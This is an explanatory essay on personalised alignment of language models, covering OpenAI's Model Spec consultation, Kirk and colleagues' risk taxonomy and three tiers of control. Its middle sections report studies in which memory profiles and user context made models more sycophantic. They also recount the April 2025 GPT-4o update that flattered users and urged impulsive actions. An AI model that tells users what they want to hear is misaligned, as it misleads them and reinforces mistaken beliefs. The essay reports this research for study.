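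OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling participants on political content. People who rank four responses to one prompt aren't considering what would happen if a campaign sent out millions of personalised messages. But the same argument counts against treating their rankings as approval of the rules OpenAI did adopt, and OpenAI didn't take the final wording back to participants. They supplied what Coyne calls evidence, but OpenAI's staff kept the authority to decide which proposals to accept. The staff were less likely to accept changes to rules that ranked higher in the Spec's order of priority.

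Minority views can disappear even when researchers set out to record them. In *CoVal*, a January 2026 follow-up, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 criteria for good responses from the same study, most of them written by participants, along with a shorter version containing up to four popular, compatible criteria per prompt. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes a request to explain the relevant Islamic context and another to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The short version includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

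In follow-up tests, scores based on these criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of comparisons, but matched individual participants' choices on only a little over 60%.

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to its Model Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The public can send feedback, which OpenAI says has led to many changes, but there is no public vote. The entry for the Spec's August update in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists clearer principles on how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and does not mention a new public consultation.

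## Would it be better to let each user adapt the model, within limits?

Consulting the public still produces one set of rules for everybody. The critics of the "tyranny of the crowdworker" wanted developers to openly adapt models to each user instead. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) call this personalised alignment in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, and define it as adapting a model's outputs to the individual user.

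### Adding the user to the formula

At each position t in a text, a language model calculates how probable every possible next word (or word fragment) w_t is, given all the words so far, w_<t:

p(w_t | w_<t)

Personalised alignment makes that probability depend on the user, U_i, as well:

p(w_t | w_<t, U_i)

Two people who type the same question can then get different answers. The formula doesn't specify how the developer supplies U_i. The simplest way is to put a description of the user, or notes from earlier chats, before the conversation. U_i is then more text, and everyone still shares one trained model. A developer could also let the model search the user's files, or train a separate version on that user's ratings. Users may supply the information deliberately, such as by asking for short answers, or the system may infer it from how they behave.

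In their 2023 preprint, Kirk and colleagues wanted models to adapt to a user's preferred style, personal details and values. Few people would object to a tutor that remembers which topics a pupil has mastered. Adapting to values is more contentious, but the complaint about crowdworkers was mostly about values.

In the earlier made-up example, no shared policy could satisfy more than 55% of users, but a model adapted to each user's preference could satisfy everyone. A model that has to predict those preferences does better than the best shared response only if it is right more than 55% of the time. If users split 90 to 10, it would have to be right more than 90% of the time. Personalisation can therefore help most where opinion is evenly divided, and a wrong prediction can leave a user worse off than a common default would.

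### Why the benefits and risks come in pairs

Kirk and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of what personalisation might do, based on earlier lists of AI harms and on research into social media and recommender systems. They set most of the risks beside a related benefit:

| Level | Benefit | Risk | What the risk involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Efficiency | Effort | Users do unpaid work by giving feedback |
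| Individual | Usefulness | Dependency | Users rely on the model too much |
| Individual | Respect for values | Bias reinforcement | The model confirms what users already believe |
| Individual | Autonomy | Profiling | The system puts people into categories without their consent |
| Individual | Empathy and companionship | Anthropomorphism | Users treat the model as a person and become attached to it |
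| Individual | (none of its own) | Loss of privacy | Providers collect more personal data |
| Societal | Inclusion and accessibility | Unequal access | People who can't afford or reach the technology fall behind |
| Societal | Diversity and representation | Polarisation | People meet fewer views that differ from their own |
| Societal | Democratisation and participation | Malicious use | People adapt models for fraud, abuse or manipulation |
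| Societal | Labour productivity | Labour displacement | Automation replaces jobs, including crowdwork |
| Societal | (none of its own) | Environmental harm | Training, storage and use consume more energy |

A benefit and its risk often have the same cause. Suppose a model has learned that a user distrusts conventional medicine. This information could help the model address their worries when they ask how to prepare for a hospital stay, but it could also bias the answer towards what they already believe when they ask whether a herbal remedy cures an infection. Other benefits and risks are less closely linked. For example, democratisation carries a risk of malicious use because people with bad aims can also shape the model.

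How the system learns about the user affects which risks matter most. Kirk and colleagues expect more profiling and loss of privacy when the system infers traits from behaviour, and more reinforcement of users' existing tastes when they rate responses. They don't rank the risks by likelihood or severity.

Kirk, Hale and Vidgen (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs)*, announced the article's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2024. By then ChatGPT could remember details about its users, which the team had only predicted in the preprint. They had also revised the taxonomy. Respect for values had been part of a broader benefit called "utility" and became a separate entry opposite bias reinforcement. "Addiction and over-reliance" became "dependency". In the preprint, the team expected the effects on jobs to fall mostly on minimum-wage and routine work. In the article's text,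 they suggest that higher-income office jobs may be hit harder, although the table still singles out minimum-wage and routine jobs.

### Three tiers of control

The "limits" in the proposal come from three sets of decisions, and nobody lower down can override a restriction from higher up. The 2024 article keeps this structure but drops the numbered tiers of the preprint in favour of a diagram of overlapping bounds. OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar hierarchy:

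| Tier | Who decides | Name in the 2024 article | Nearest equivalent in OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal restrictions | Lawmakers, with the model provider enforcing them | Formal regulatory bounds | Some of the hard rules that developers and users can't override |
| Provider's limits | The model provider, or a company that builds an application on the model | Discretionary organisational bounds | OpenAI's other hard rules, and developers' instructions |
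| User's choices | The user | Zone of personalised alignment | Users' instructions, which can change many defaults |

A user might ask a chatbot to argue only for their own party from now on. This request passes the legal tier because arguing for a lawful party is legal in a democracy. A later request to threaten the party's opponents with violence would fail it.

The provider's limits are less predictable. One model provider may allow any lawful politics, while another allows only centrist positions. Even if the provider allows partisan assistants, a company that runs a homework app on the model could require it to present several viewpoints on contentious topics, and pupils could not override that. On a general chatbot with no such requirement, users could choose a partisan assistant.

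The 2023 preprint was stricter about this kind of request. In it, Kirk and colleagues suggested that models could express different political views within the limits of liberal democratic values, which would rule out fascism. In the later article, they leave the decision to each company, and imagine one developer that lets users align a model with far-right or far-left values and another whose content policy forbids it.

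OpenAI's equivalent is its "chain of command", which puts OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from developers (the businesses that build products on its models), then instructions from users. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that its hard rules cover catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, breaches of the law and attempts to undermine the chain of command. The top level therefore combines legal limits with the company's own judgment, whereas Kirk and colleagues separate them.

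OpenAI also makes a distinction that the three tiers lack. Its models may adjust their tone or style in response to hints, but they should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only when someone explicitly tells them to. Users can therefore have a partisan chatbot if they ask for one and the developer hasn't ruled it out, but a chatbot shouldn't start arguing for a user's politics just because it has detected them. This is a sensible addition, because it separates what users have chosen from what the system has guessed about them. A request to tailor political messages to particular voters would still be subject to the limit that OpenAI kept after its 2025 consultation. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet follow these rules fully.

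### Does knowing the user make a model more sycophantic?

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. It is the part of bias reinforcement that researchers have tested most directly.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations. For two weeks, 38 people, all students at US colleges, took their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini, and sent it 90 queries each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't even suggest that the person had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no information about the user, with a participant's full chat history, and with a short memory profile distilled from that history. The changes below are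 in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the five models, a summary of the user did far more harm than the conversations it came from. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found a similar pattern in tests of three memory systems and five models. The memory systems increased sycophancy more than plain chat history did, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories. However, part of Jain's result may come from the prompt that supplied the profiles, which was designed for personalisation and could itself have made the models more sycophantic.

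Jain and colleagues also asked participants to rate how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Chat history brought the explanations closer to those views only when the model could infer them accurately, and then by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. Under the taxonomy, a closer match to the user's politics is both a benefit (respect for values) and a risk (bias reinforcement).

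A later experiment at Meta tried to separate justified from unjustified agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of 953 invented people, each message making a claim, and labelled whether the claim deserved support. They then measured how often 14 models endorsed, or failed to challenge, claims that needed correction. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the invented person directly before their message raised this rate by 6.97 percentage points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone can't explain the increase.

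The rate rose for all 14 models, but by only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Putting a long, unrelated conversation about science and mathematics between the profile and the message also reduced the increase, to 2.42 points above the rate without personalisation. The people were synthetic and the messages were designed to invite agreement, so these figures don't measure how often real users get bad advice.

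The small effects for Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.1 suggest that personalisation doesn't have to make models sycophantic. But a model could also resist sycophancy by ignoring the user's profile, and neither study measured whether the resistant models still adapted usefully to the user.

Personal details also matter when users argue back. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), models became more likely to adopt the user's position over ten rounds of objections. Objections full of the user's own language and experience had a significantly greater effect than generic ones, but mildly personalised objections did not.

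### What happened when OpenAI used its users' ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

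Users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. It also wrote that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later experiments by Jain, Bhattacharjee and their colleagues suggest a more general problem, at least for the models they tested.

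The episode is weaker evidence against personalised alignment than it may look, because OpenAI pooled everyone's ratings to train one shared model and changed several things at once. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* treated the failure as a reason to give users more control, arguing that one default can't suit the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week. But the episode does count against assuming that users' ratings are better than those of paid outsiders, since people rating answers to their own questions have a stake in being told that they are right.

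Some of Meta's data fit this explanation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined which responses people preferred when someone made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers to their own prompts, the more validating response won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. The margin was 3.4 points among Anthropic's crowdworkers and −2.3 points among the annotators in Community Alignment, Meta's five-country dataset. But across all types of claim, Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured validation slightly more than Arena's users did (10.6 points against 8.6). The datasets also contain different questions and responses, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

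### Guessing a user's views from their demographics

A new user has given the model no feedback to learn from. In the 2023 preprint, Kirk and colleagues mention grouping such users with like-minded people as a possible solution. They warn elsewhere that assumptions based on demographics are a form of profiling. Two recent studies tested how well models can use demographic descriptions.

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) asked 23 openly available models to rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness on five-point scales. They scored how closely the distribution of each model's predicted ratings matched that of real annotators from a given group, from 0 (as different as possible) to 1 (identical). When the prompt included no demographic profile, the models trained to follow instructions were on average closer to white annotators than to Black or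 Asian ones. A user might try to correct this by telling the model whom to represent.

Asking those models to answer as a Black annotator instead lowered their match with Black annotators by 0.033 on average, and by 0.074 on offensiveness. A drop of 0.074 is equivalent to moving about 30% of the predicted ratings one step further from the annotators' ratings on the five-point scale. For Black women, the match on offensiveness fell by 0.087. The match with men and with white annotators improved slightly. Versions of the models without instruction training improved for every group, so that training is a likely source of the problem.

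The models seem to have exaggerated a stereotype. Black annotators rated texts as more offensive than average by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a Black profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Each text had only about six ratings, so the figures for any one group on any one text are rough. The researchers found similar patterns with a second measure that is less sensitive to the small number of ratings.

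Adding more demographic traits to the prompt doesn't reliably help. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the available traits with five models on five tasks. Agreement with human annotators usually peaked at one to three traits and fell when the prompt included all of them. Four of the five models did better on toxicity with a well-chosen profile than with none, but four did best on politeness with no profile.

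Both studies concern group labels, whereas full personalised alignment relies on what the individual has said or chosen. That is a better basis, because demographic labels only weakly predict an individual's ratings. The results are a reason to be wary of using group labels as a shortcut, particularly for the minorities whom personalisation is supposed to serve better.

### Objections to the proposal

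The three tiers establish who decides, but Kirk and colleagues admit that they have no full set of principles for placing a restriction in one tier or another. Existing law fills part of the top tier, and the 2024 article adds some philosophical candidates for the rest without choosing among them. These would give different answers about the partisan chatbot. John Stuart Mill's harm principle would allow it if it harmed nobody else, while the article suggests that Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas might require personal choices to strengthen the common good. Defenders can fairly reply that agreeing on who decides is useful even when people disagree about the decision, as in a constitution. But that makes it more important who the deciders are.

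In practice, companies make many of these decisions. A limit set by a popular model's provider applies to every application built on the model and to everyone who uses those applications. Users who never change the settings also get the provider's default, including whatever the original raters contributed to it. Kirk and colleagues accept that this power is both an opportunity and a threat, and assume that providers will act in good faith or that regulators will make them. Users can also switch to a provider with different limits, and critics can at least object to rules that providers publish.

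Provider control isn't a dependable safeguard against flattery either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of a small Llama model using an AI judge, which was instructed to emphasise one of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, or its opposite. Copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for copies trained to show the opposites. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, so the result shows that well-meant standards can encourage sycophancy, but not how often they do.

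The scheme is harder to apply to openly released models, because anyone with enough skill and computing power can download one, remove the provider's limits and host the result. The preprint acknowledges this, using Meta's LLaMA as its example. The law still applies to people who use such a model for fraud or threats. Most people also reach language models through hosted products, where a provider can enforce limits. The tiers can therefore govern ordinary use much better than they can stop a determined extremist.

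The last objection is that users who correct a model to suit themselves do unpaid work that benefits the provider, whereas crowdworkers are paid to rate responses. People whom the default serves badly would have the most correcting to do. The amount of work could also be large. Kirk and colleagues note that most preference models learned from fewer than 50,000 data points. At ten ratings a day, one person would need 500 days to provide even a tenth of that number.

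A provider can reduce the burden on users by inferring their preferences from their behaviour or from the preferences of similar users, but both methods require more profiling. Writing a few instructions takes users less work than rating thousands of responses and leaves the provider less to guess about who they are, though it favours users who know what to ask for.
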